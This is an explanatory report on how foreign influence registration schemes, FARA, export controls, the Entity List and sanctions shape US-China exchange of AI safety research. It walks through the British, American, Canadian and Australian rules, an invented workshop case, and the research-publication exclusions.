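# How foreign influence, research security and export control rules affect AI safety research exchange between rival states

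## Exchange between rival states and the rules that touch it

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities and checking claims about them. Safety researchers in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, read each other's papers, meet at conferences and sometimes write together, while their governments compete over the same technology. Both governments have laws against the theft of research, covert foreign influence and the sale of sensitive technology abroad, and those laws apply to safety researchers much as they do to other scientists. Some of the laws forbid particular exchanges, while others make lawful exchanges slow or risky enough that people give them up.

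Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the United States' most frequent foreign partner and has remained so since. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so a rule that reduces foreign co-authorship directly affects a minority of the field's output.

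### What the research consists of

AI safety research includes evaluations, interpretability and verification. Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities, and companies run many of them before they release a model. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Interpretability research studies a model's inner workings and aims to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Verification means checking a claim, as when an outsider tries to confirm that a developer trained a given model on a given set of data. Any agreement between rivals to limit what they train would need verification methods, since neither side would take the other's word.

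Much of this work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve good or harmful purposes. Export control officials use the term more narrowly, for civilian goods and knowledge that also have military uses. A thorough test of whether a model can help someone make chemical or biological weapons has to draw on knowledge of how people make them, so a government may regard the test itself as sensitive. Safety methods can also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard safety technique, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite this technique as one that also improves performance. A government that wants its rival's models to be safer may therefore have to accept that they also become more useful.

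Sharing knowledge about a model is also different from sharing the model itself. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Sharing the weights hands over the whole product of the training, whereas a paper that describes a safety test shares only a method. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", while others guard them closely. Outside testers do not always need the weights, because a developer can let them query the model over the internet, but some research, especially on a model's inner workings, needs much deeper access.

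### Five channels

Safety findings cross borders by publication, at conferences, in dialogues, through joint testing and with people who move.

Publication reaches the most readers and needs the least contact, since a researcher in Beijing can download a paper from California without either knowing the other. Conferences add peer review, questions and informal conversation. In joint testing, two institutions examine the same model or build a test together. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. None of the joint government tests that Bucknall and colleagues cite paired an American institute with a Chinese one.

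Students, visiting scholars and staff who change employers carry skills that they never write down, and companies' foreign laboratories also spread such skills. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI everywhere. It is hard to say whether the United States or China gained more from that laboratory, and the same uncertainty affects most arguments about sharing knowledge through the movement of people.

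Dialogues can be official (Track I), between governments, or unofficial (Track II), between scientists, former officials and other experts who do not speak for their governments. NTI, a non-profit organisation that runs such meetings on nuclear and biological dangers, adds an intermediate form, Track 1.5, in which serving officials meet with outside experts. Unofficial talks are not binding, but they can continue when official relations are bad, and their ideas sometimes reach governments. For example, the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of unofficial talks.

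In May 2024, while American and Chinese envoys held their governments' first official talks on AI in Geneva, a group of experts from the two countries met unofficially in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the Thailand meeting as a deeper exchange. Although the experts attended unofficially, many had close government ties.

Official contact has since grown. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue to be held in November, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should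 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The amount of contact an exchange requires affects how the rules apply to it. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that state shared views or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue a goal jointly. "Cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers of 27 nations and the European Union affirmed common aims for AI without undertaking any joint project. The American and British test of o1 was collaboration. By these definitions, the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans and not AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons was coordination, because each side could carry it out at home. Collaboration requires somebody to share data,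 equipment, access or staff, and most of the legal problems arise from that sharing.

### Why governments hold back and researchers press on

Governments most fear losing an advantage, espionage and covert influence. A state that leads in AI, or believes it does, may refuse joint work because the rival would gain more from it. President Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but also said, The Straits Times reported, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In espionage, a visitor or research partner passes on what the host meant to keep secret. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe talks that went ahead amid accusations of AI theft. Covert influence is a concern because an expert who argues for a policy at a conference may be working for a foreign state, and the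 audience cannot tell.

Dialogues carry a milder version of the same dangers. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that participants may spread knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use capability, and may accidentally reveal what their own side's systems can do.

Safety researchers on both sides argue for exchange because an accident or a misused model in one country can do damage in another. A state that found a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves without permission would be safer if its rival used the method too. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led group with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge calls for shared evaluation, verification and incident reporting. The group assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements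 for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. If that is right, many countries would have little to send through an international alert channel even if governments agreed to create one.

There is also a case for exchange based on national interest alone. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for American officials to attend, but it gives Chinese officials an equally good reason to be careful about what they say there.

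A Cold War precedent suggests how both cases can hold at once. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides plainly gained from fewer accidents and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without disclosing anything sensitive about the weapons. Not every AI safety finding can be explained without disclosing something sensitive. The danger of sharing therefore depends on the finding, and a general argument for or against sharing AI safety research settles very little.

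### Four families of rule

The laws at issue fall into four families, and none of them has AI safety as its main object.

Influence registration laws require people to declare certain work they do for a foreign state, so that foreign influence isn't hidden. They mainly affect dialogues, conferences and other events that a foreign government pays for or directs. Under research security rules, funders, universities and governments set conditions on foreign ties, partners and visitors to prevent theft or misuse of research. These rules affect joint projects, co-authored papers and the movement of people. Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad or to foreign persons. They most affect joint testing and foreign staff, and in the United States they largely exempt research intended for open publication. Sanctions forbid most dealings with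 listed people and organisations, and can affect any of the five channels if a listed party takes part, even as the author of a paper.

China has its own rules on data, technology exports and researchers' travel, so an exchange may need to satisfy two governments with opposite worries.

A university researcher faces these families of rules together, as checks to complete before the work begins. Bucknall and colleagues describe the usual checks: the researcher considers whether others could misuse the results and whether the partner has military links, looks up the partner and the partner's institution on sanctions lists, and consults the US Commerce Department's list of controlled items, which includes some encryption software. They add that few of these tools address the specifics of any one technology. A researcher can complete every check and still not know whether a given safety test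 would help a rival.

### The chilling effect

Uncertainty of that sort can stop an exchange that no rule forbids. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces the conventional legal account of chilling effects largely to a 1978 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. In that account, a chilling effect occurs when a person gives up a lawful activity for fear of punishment. Penney considers this account narrow and weakly supported by evidence, and argues that people mostly adapt to what they take to be the norm around them, whether or not they have weighed a legal risk.

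Clearer guidance should help if fear of punishment is the cause, because researchers who learn that a project is legal will go ahead with it. It may do little if the cause is conformity, since a department where nobody coauthors papers with Chinese colleagues any longer may well continue that way after lawyers have approved such work.

The best-known American example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ended in early 2022. According to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*, the department brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent on the theory that their contacts had helped to pass sensitive technology to the Chinese government, and most of the cases ended in not-guilty verdicts or hung juries. Even so, *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), which surveyed 1,304 tenured and tenure-track scientists of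 Chinese descent at American universities, found fear and anxiety that led them to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. The survey covers science in general, not AI safety, and people who consider leaving often stay. But it does show that a campaign against a few dozen people can affect far more people whom prosecutors never approached.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

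Four kinds of evidence help show how far the rules affect the exchange of safety research. The texts of the rules show what a researcher may do, must declare or needs a licence for, but not how many researchers misread them or stay away to be safe. Statistical studies of co-authorship, citation and output can show whether scientists in the two countries worked together less after a rule or a campaign began. It is harder to establish the cause, since a pandemic, a visa backlog and a prosecution can all fall in the same years. Recent cases, such as the 2026 dispute over sanctioned authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, show how a rule comes to affect a particular exchange and who decides to be cautious, though a few cases cannot show how common such episodes are. Technical analysis of the findings themselves is needed to judge which of them a state could share with its rival without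 making the rival more dangerous.

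## Influence registration laws and what they ask of researchers

Influence registration laws punish people for failing to declare work for a foreign state, but do not prohibit the work itself. Safety researchers therefore need to know when a workshop, grant or joint paper counts as work for a state, and countries define this differently even when their laws have similar names.

### The British scheme

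The United Kingdom's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on 1 July 2025 under the National Security Act 2023. Its political influence tier applies to arrangements with any foreign government except Ireland's. It covers attempts to influence an election, a decision by ministers or their departments, a political party's proceedings or a member of one of the UK's legislatures. The enhanced tier applies only to states and bodies that ministers have specified as a risk, but by default it covers anything done in the UK at the direction of those states or bodies, including research. The states specified as of October 2025 were Russia and Iran, according to The Guardian's *China warned Foreign Office over new rules* (2025).

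For universities, the terms come from the Home Office's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* (2025):

| | Political influence tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to register | 28 days from the arrangement; work may start meanwhile | 10 days from the arrangement, and before any work starts |
| Public register | Yes, with exceptions for safety, crime and commercial secrets | Only if the arrangement involves political influence |
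| Maximum sentence | 2 years | 5 years |

Registration takes effect on submission, so nobody has to wait for the government to approve a project. Registrants must report material changes, such as a six-month extension, within 14 days.

Under both tiers, the duty to register applies only if the foreign power *directs* the activity. The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), which covers the enhanced tier, defines a direction as an order or instruction that the recipient has to follow, whether formally or informally. A contract is the clearest example. A request can also be a direction if the state has power over the recipient, attaches a threat or offers something in return. The Home Office's examples of such offers include travel expenses, academic honours and "future favourable treatment", all of which are common in academic life. A ministry that asks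 a British scientist to organise a meeting in London and offers to cover the costs has probably given a direction.

The scheme does not cover talks that produce no agreement or anything that takes place wholly abroad. A British researcher who speaks at a workshop in Beijing has nothing to register, even if a Chinese ministry paid for the flight and chose the subject.

The party that makes the arrangement has to register it. A university registers its own agreements, while an academic who makes a private deal is personally responsible for registering it, even if they arranged it from a university email address. If other people working on the project have information suggesting that a state directed it, they must check that someone has registered the arrangement, but they do not have to look for such information.

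### Joint research, funding and state universities

Most joint research stays outside the political influence tier. The Home Office tells academics that they need not register a project under that tier if they have complete discretion over its conclusions and recommendations. They may take a foreign government's money, accept its conditions on how to do the research and then present their own policy proposals to MPs. They have to register if the foreign government instructs them to include a particular proposal. But because the tier is aimed at hidden influence, they need not register if the published report states that a foreign power directed it.

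The enhanced tier has stricter rules on funding. In one Home Office example, a specified foreign power gives a university a grant for research on the use of AI in healthcare. The university must register because the grant has a condition attached and the research takes place in the UK. This applies however small the state's share of the budget is, and even though the work has nothing to do with politics. A donation for medical research in general would not need to be registered, because the recipient could spend it as it saw fit.

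How the British scheme treats state-owned universities matters a great deal for work with China, where the state runs most of the leading universities. Under the scheme, government ownership alone does not make a university a foreign power. Even if ministers specify the government that owns it, the university stays outside the enhanced tier unless they name it as well. A British laboratory could therefore accept a grant with detailed conditions from such a university without registering, provided the government itself was not involved in the grant.

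A visiting professor from a specified country has to register if their government funded the trip on condition that they engage with British researchers, but not just because they come from that country. A host who knows about the condition should check before the visit.

Arrangements to which the British state is a party are also exempt. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of a government department, so a testing agreement it signed with a foreign ministry would not need to be registered. The scheme therefore burdens unofficial exchange more than official exchange.

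### The argument over China

The Independent's *Scheme to register foreign agents comes into force* reported that China was not in the enhanced tier at its launch, and the omission has drawn criticism since. An opinion piece in UnHerd argued that a government which had just acknowledged China as a national security threat should treat it as one, though it also called for listing the United States. The Guardian reported that ministers might instead list only particular parts of the Chinese political system accused of interference, and in March 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the government was considering listing certain Chinese state-owned entities.

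The government had not decided whether to add countries by 21 May 2026. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether two recent convictions would change its mind, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson replied that it had "not made any final decisions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026).

If the UK listed the whole Chinese government, a British university would have to register before it began a project under a conditional grant from a Chinese ministry, or before it hosted a conference that the ministry had told it to hold. Joint work with a Chinese university would not require registration unless the ministry directed it or the British government named the university. Registrations that concern only research would stay off the public register, making them much less embarrassing. The heavier burden would probably be caution, because a five-year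 maximum sentence gives university lawyers a reason to advise against anything doubtful. The narrower option of naming only certain entities might barely affect AI researchers, but it could matter a lot if one of those entities ran an AI laboratory, since a named entity must also register its own activities in the UK.

### The American Foreign Agents Registration Act

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to counter Nazi propaganda, is worded far more broadly than the British scheme. According to ICNL (2026), a centre for non-profit law, a person must register if they are an agent of a foreign principal, engage in a covered activity and have no exemption.

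A foreign principal can be a foreign government, company, university or charity, or a private individual abroad. An agent is anyone who acts at a foreign principal's "order, request, or under the direction or control". Acting for an intermediary that a foreign principal finances "in major part", a phrase the Act does not define, can also make someone an agent. Covered activities include any attempt to influence the American public, or a section of it, on US policy, and informing a foreign principal about US policy. On a literal reading, an American who explains the AI bills before Congress to a Chinese university, at the university's request, has done something that requires registration.

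Nobody enforces the Act that literally. *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises on the Act, lists think tanks and universities among the organizations whose routine work a literal reading could cover. Some courts have held that a "request" must go to specific people and can't be a general plea. Courts have also found that shared staff, shared facilities and similar opinions did not make one group the agent of another, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*.

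The statute, as published by govinfo, exempts people who engage *only* in genuine religious, scholastic, academic, scientific or artistic pursuits. But the Justice Department's regulations, in the eCFR's *Administration and Enforcement of Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, as Amended*, withdraw the exemption from anyone who engages in political activities for the foreign principal, and put the burden of proof on whoever claims it. The exemption covers a joint paper on interpretability, but it would not help an American who wrote a joint paper urging Congress to require testing at the Chinese author's request, because that is a political activity. The American who merely explained pending bills to a Chinese university has a better claim to the exemption, since informing a foreign principal is a separate category from trying to influence Americans.

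Policy work can instead rely on an exemption for activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". In March 2024 the Justice Department applied it to an American non-profit that had taken a grant from a foreign one. By ICNL's account, the department did so because no foreign government directed the work, the work served the American group's own aims, and the foreign funder had no significant influence over it. In June 2025 it reached a similar conclusion about a non-profit where a foreign entity could appoint the director. Some newer opinions have been stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach*, the department reads this exemption narrowly and holds that paying out money for a foreign entity, or publicising material for it, can make someone an agent.

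An organiser in doubt can pay $96 to ask the department for its view. Under the regulations, the department is supposed to respond within 30 days, but it may decline to state a position. It does not accept hypothetical or anonymous questions, so the organiser has to name the foreign partner and describe the agreement to the National Security Division, which may keep the file and use it for any governmental purpose. If an American asked about a nervous Chinese colleague, the colleague might well end the collaboration.

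Those who do register must file within ten days of becoming an agent, report every six months, label the material they distribute and keep records open to inspection. Wilful failure to comply is punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

The US Department of Justice may soon change the rules. Its January 2025 proposal, *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations*, would alter several exemptions and definitions. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department announced it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals, without giving a date. The department had not adopted the rule by September.

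A second law, Section 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States as the agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, even if the agent does nothing political. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) says the cases generally involve something close to espionage, such as secretly gathering information or procuring technology. A researcher who quietly collected details of a laboratory's models for a foreign ministry would face greater legal risk under Section 951 than under FARA.

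Section 117 of the Higher Education Act also requires American universities to report foreign money. Twice a year, they must tell the Department of Education about gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year from a single foreign source. In March 2025 the House of Representatives voted to lower the threshold to $50,000, and to zero for China and other "countries of concern", but the Senate would also have to approve the change. The duty falls on the institution and doesn't depend on political influence. A university must therefore report a large contract with a Chinese company even if it covers purely technical safety research, but doesn't have to report an unfunded paper that two professors write together.

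### One invented case in London and Washington

Suppose a non-profit invites six safety researchers from Chinese state universities to a workshop. They publish a joint statement recommending that governments require safety tests before any company releases an advanced model. A month later, a Chinese ministry asks the non-profit to brief legislators on the recommendation, and it agrees.

The workshop would not require registration if it were held in London. China is not on the enhanced tier, and the visitors' universities are not foreign powers. The joint statement is meant to influence government policy, but no state told the signatories what to write. If the ministry had dictated the recommendation, the non-profit would have to register or state on the document that the ministry had directed it.

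The briefing could trigger registration, because the political influence tier protects MPs, among others, and a ministry counts as a foreign power. But a request with nothing attached is probably not a direction. It would become one if the ministry offered to pay for the next workshop, or hinted that the six researchers would otherwise not travel again. In a similar Home Office example of a direction, a foreign government tells a research institute what to put in a policy brief and implies that an existing commercial deal depends on it. If the ministry's request became a direction, the non-profit would have 28 days to register. It could not avoid registering by labelling the briefing, because that exemption covers public communications, not private ones.

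The workshop is also safe in Washington, as long as it stays scientific. The joint statement is riskier because it tries to influence Americans on US policy. The academic exemption therefore doesn't apply, and the Chinese signatories and their universities all count as foreign principals under FARA. The non-profit has a good case that it isn't their agent if it wrote and published the statement for its own reasons. That case is weaker if its emails show that the visitors asked it to put their views before the American public, since Caplin & Drysdale list emails among the practical signs lawyers use to identify an agent.

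The non-profit should expect to register under FARA within ten days because of the briefing. A foreign government made a specific request to it, and members of Congress count as officials under the regulations. FARA can apply without payment or a threat. The non-profit could argue that the briefing mainly served its own aims, but the department's 2024 opinion excused a group that no foreign government had directed, and the non-profit would have to explain the ministry's request.

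The same request can thus trigger a duty to register in Washington but not in London. In either city, the non-profit would have had nothing to declare if it had briefed legislators on its own initiative, before any ministry asked. ICNL advises non-profits to make their independence clear and to avoid phrases such as "at the request of" a foreign body when these misdescribe the relationship. This advice is sound, but it protects only groups that are independent.

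### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Canada's Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act came into force on 4 August 2026. Under the Act, anyone who undertakes to influence a Canadian political or governmental process under the direction of a foreign principal, or "in association with" one, must register within 14 days. The phrase "in association with" covers more than the British test does. In the Government of Canada's *Interpretation bulletin* (2026) on arrangements, the commissioner who runs the registry lists coordinated messages and shared platforms as possible signs of association, and says that the foreign side need not have control. He also says that a meeting, a shared opinion or an intellectual exchange may not be enough on its own.

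Canada also differs from Britain on state universities. Under the Government of Canada's *Interpretation bulletin* (2026), foreign principals include educational institutions that a foreign state effectively controls. If the invented non-profit were in Ottawa and had agreed the wording and timing of its policy statement with a Chinese state university, it might have to register at that point, before any ministry had asked it for anything.

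In its *February 2026 Submission on proposed foreign influence transparency and accountability regulations* (2026), Universities Canada, which represents 97 universities, described a Canadian who writes a policy-related paper with a colleague at a foreign state university. It said that if the colleague ought to register but refuses, publishing the paper could put the colleague in breach of Canadian law, while removing the colleague's name would be unethical. The group asked for an exemption for academic publications. The government refused, explaining in the Canada Gazette's *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Regulations* (2026) that universities do so many things that any exemption would be hard to write without loopholes.

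In Canada, the registration problem is confined to policy work. A witness told a parliamentary committee that research with a publicly funded foreign university needs no registration if it doesn't concern a political or governmental process (openparliament.ca). A new method for testing models would normally be exempt, but a paper on how Ottawa should regulate those models might not be. The boundary is still unclear, and Young and Cowen (2026), in *Federal Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act*, told colleagues at the University of Toronto that they might wish to register whenever the criteria appear to be met. The University of Calgary's *Foreign Influence Transparency Registry* asks staff to consult a compliance team first. Penalties range from $250 to $1 million, and the commissioner publishes the name of each violator.

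Australia's scheme, in place since 2018, covers people who act for foreign principals "for the purpose of political or governmental influence", according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme regulatory functions*. Universities Canada reports that many Australian universities have concluded that ordinary academic papers fall outside the scheme, but this is their own interpretation and no exemption guarantees it. The University of Melbourne spent over $1 million on compliance in about four years, and another $1 million on a system for disclosing foreign engagements. The Canadian government's draft had estimated the cost to all Canadian universities, charities and non-profits together at $32,600 over ten years.

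The Australian government can also declare that an organisation is related to a foreign government, which helps settle whether people acting for it must register. It made a provisional declaration in May 2026 about an association that promotes trade and cultural ties with China, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Provisional Transparency Notice* (2026).

The European Union has no common registry. In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive that would require people who lobby for governments outside the Union to register. It had not become law by the end of 2025, and each member state would still have to write it into national law after adoption. Until then, researchers in the EU are subject to whatever rules their own country has.

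### Disclosure and stigma

The case for these laws is that an audience can judge advice better if it knows who asked the speaker to give it. A legislator who hears that China favours a particular way of verifying AI training would want to know whether the speaker reached that view independently. The Canadian government argues that a registry separates open influence from covert interference and lets the security services concentrate on covert interference. On that view, disclosure might also protect honest exchange, because a properly registered safety group can point to its registration if it is accused of working secretly for Beijing.

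People may treat registration itself as an accusation. The Home Office says that registering doesn't make an activity illegitimate, but FARA's sponsors in the 1930s hoped that the "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists, and the law still calls everyone who registers a foreign agent. ICNL warns that some non-profit employees may refuse projects that would put their names on a FARA form, for fear of harming their careers. Registered agents were also ineligible for forgivable federal loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. The label could end an expert's role in a dialogue if that role depends on their own government's trust, even though registration was meant to make such work respectable.

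No one knows how often registration laws lead people to abandon meetings. Seven respondents to the Canadian consultation warned that people in immigrant communities might avoid public events for fear of surveillance or of being told to register, and some said such fears already affected how officials dealt with certain groups. These warnings are plausible, but they come from interested parties, and no count of abandoned meetings supports them. Keeping research-only registrations private, as Britain does, would address part of the concern. The public would lose little, because it has less need to know who funds a technical project than who is lobbying its representatives.

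American enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has been too erratic to be reassuring. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). That September a presidential memorandum told investigators to look for FARA violations by non-governmental organisations with close foreign ties. A year later the Justice Department publicly reminded people of the penalties and asked them to report suspected agents. On 1 December 2026 a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen, whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport, with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making false statements, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a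 Foreign Agent* (2026).

ICNL's history of FARA enforcement includes no registration or prosecution over AI safety work. The cases it covers involve Nazi propaganda, alleged communists, lobbyists for foreign governments and state-owned media, and ICNL describes prosecutions of non-profits as historically rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no safety group has ever registered, and in Britain the public would not see a registration for research alone. The nearest precedent dates from 1951, when the Justice Department prosecuted the scholar and civil rights activist W.E.B. Du Bois under FARA because his group had circulated an international petition against nuclear weapons without registering. The judge acquitted him.

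## What export controls and sanctions forbid and leave free

A researcher who has nothing to declare under a foreign influence registration law may still need a licence before sharing a file with a colleague. Wilfully violating US export controls or sanctions can lead to up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions.

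### When sharing knowledge is an export

In the regulations, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation, according to *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA). Instructions for training a particular model would probably qualify, but a general argument about why models might deceive their users probably wouldn't, because nobody needs it to build anything.

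BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a deemed export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can be a conversation, a written exchange or an inspection that reveals the technology. Explaining technology to a Chinese citizen in California can therefore require the same licence as emailing it to Shanghai.

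Permanent residents and naturalised citizens of the United States are exempt from the deemed export rule, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains. A Chinese citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Canada ordinarily counts as Canadian. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties. The rules also apply to American technology abroad, so a British laboratory that receives it may need a licence before showing it to a Chinese employee.

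The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A laboratory can therefore let a foreign visitor run a compiled testing program even if it would need a licence to show the visitor the source code.

Model weights do not clearly fit either category. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. Someone who only queries a model over the internet never sees its weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Outside testers who only send a model questions therefore have a good argument that they have received no export, although the June 2026 US order against foreign access to two AI models put that argument in doubt.

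Even technology that is subject to the regulations often needs no licence. Whether it needs one depends on whether it is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Items not on the list are classed as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries, including China, without a licence. Ordinary code for testing a model's honesty would probably be EAR99, but a test built on detailed knowledge of how to make a chemical weapon might not be.

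### Published information and fundamental research

These questions do not arise for most academic work, because the regulations exclude information that is already public and research intended for public release.

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance in a library, on an open website or at a conference open to interested members of the public. The section also lets authors send manuscripts, datasets and algorithms to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers and researchers doing fundamental research, provided they intend to make the material public if a journal or conference accepts it. An American with that intention can therefore email a draft and its data to a co-author in Beijing before publication. Encryption software must meet extra conditions even after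 publication.

BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* sets out the fundamental research exclusion. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. The exclusion applies regardless of employer, so an interpretability paper that a company is free to publish is exempt, just as one from a university would be.

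This exclusion reflects a Cold War policy. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American science at open meetings. In 1982 authors withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that year that open university research accounted for very little of the harmful leakage to the Soviet Union. On 21 September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), under which the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work. In 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed that the policy still applied.

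NSDD-189 protects research less than researchers sometimes suppose. It permits restrictions that Congress has put into law, and a president could revoke it. It also separates fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, which in 1985 roughly meant separating universities from companies. In AI, companies do much of the safety research on the most advanced models, and they keep many details of those models secret.

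### Where the research exclusion fails

The exclusion covers the results of research but not the controlled material that goes into it. Suppose a company lends a university the weights of an unreleased model for an interpretability study. The findings are exempt if the university is free to publish them, but the weights remain subject to the regulations. If releasing the weights required a licence, a Chinese doctoral student could co-author the paper but could not access the weights without one.

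Code loses the exclusion once its owners decide to keep it private. Safety researchers often have good reasons to do so. They may publish the results of a test but withhold the questions, so that developers cannot train their models to pass it. They may also withhold prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, since anyone could misuse them. Withholding this material brings it under export control, which publishing it would avoid, so a responsible team can end up with more legal work than a careless one.

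Contracts can also remove the exclusion. Research still qualifies if a sponsor temporarily delays publication to protect a patent or checks the paper for confidential information that the sponsor supplied. It stops qualifying if the researchers accept other restrictions on publication, and qualifies again once those restrictions end. A company that gives a university access to a model can insist on removing its trade secrets from the paper without affecting the exclusion. But if the university also agrees to let the company suppress embarrassing results, the work becomes subject to the regulations.

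The fundamental research exclusion also doesn't apply while a government funding agency can refuse permission to publish or bars non-citizens from the project. A clause that only restates researchers' duties under export control law doesn't affect the exclusion.

Speaking at an invitation-only workshop does not count as publication, because the workshop is not an open conference. Participants can still discuss results they intend to publish. But an employee who describes her company's unpublished training methods to foreign colleagues has released technology, even if the conversation is informal.

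### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN list) names people and organisations with whom Americans may have almost no dealings. BIS's *Export Compliance Resources for Academic Institutions* notes that the government's online search tool covers both lists. A researcher who finds a partner's name there must therefore check which list it came from. Conference organisers faced such questions in the dispute over sanctioned authors at NeurIPS 2026.

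The Entity List restricts sending items to listed organisations but doesn't forbid contact with them. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025), some entries cover everything subject to the regulations and others only certain items. Caltech's *Foreign Universities Sanctioned by the U.S. Government* (2024) shows the broadest terms for Sichuan University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. An American needs a licence to send any of them private test code, even if the code is EAR99.

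Joint research is still possible. BIS states that a collaboration limited to fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List’s licensing requirements". An American may write a paper on interpretability with a colleague at the Beijing Institute of Technology if both are free to publish and nothing controlled goes to China during the work.

Peer review is also generally unrestricted. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the engineering society IEEE, one of the largest scientific publishers, thought the rules did restrict it and barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers that were not yet public. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified how the rules applied to publishing.

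Universities often advise more caution than the regulations require. Northwestern's *Restricted Party FAQs* (2025) tells staff who are finishing a paper with someone at a restricted entity abroad not to send that entity anything, because they may need a licence. Yet section 734.7 allows authors to send draft manuscripts to foreign co-authors. The university also warns against deleting the colleague's name, which could breach research integrity rules and look to funders like concealment. It advises researchers who want to comment on a paper led by someone at a restricted entity to weigh the benefit against the risk, including any overlap with their federal funding. This advice is sensible for avoiding trouble with funders, but researchers who follow it will give up some exchanges that export law permits.

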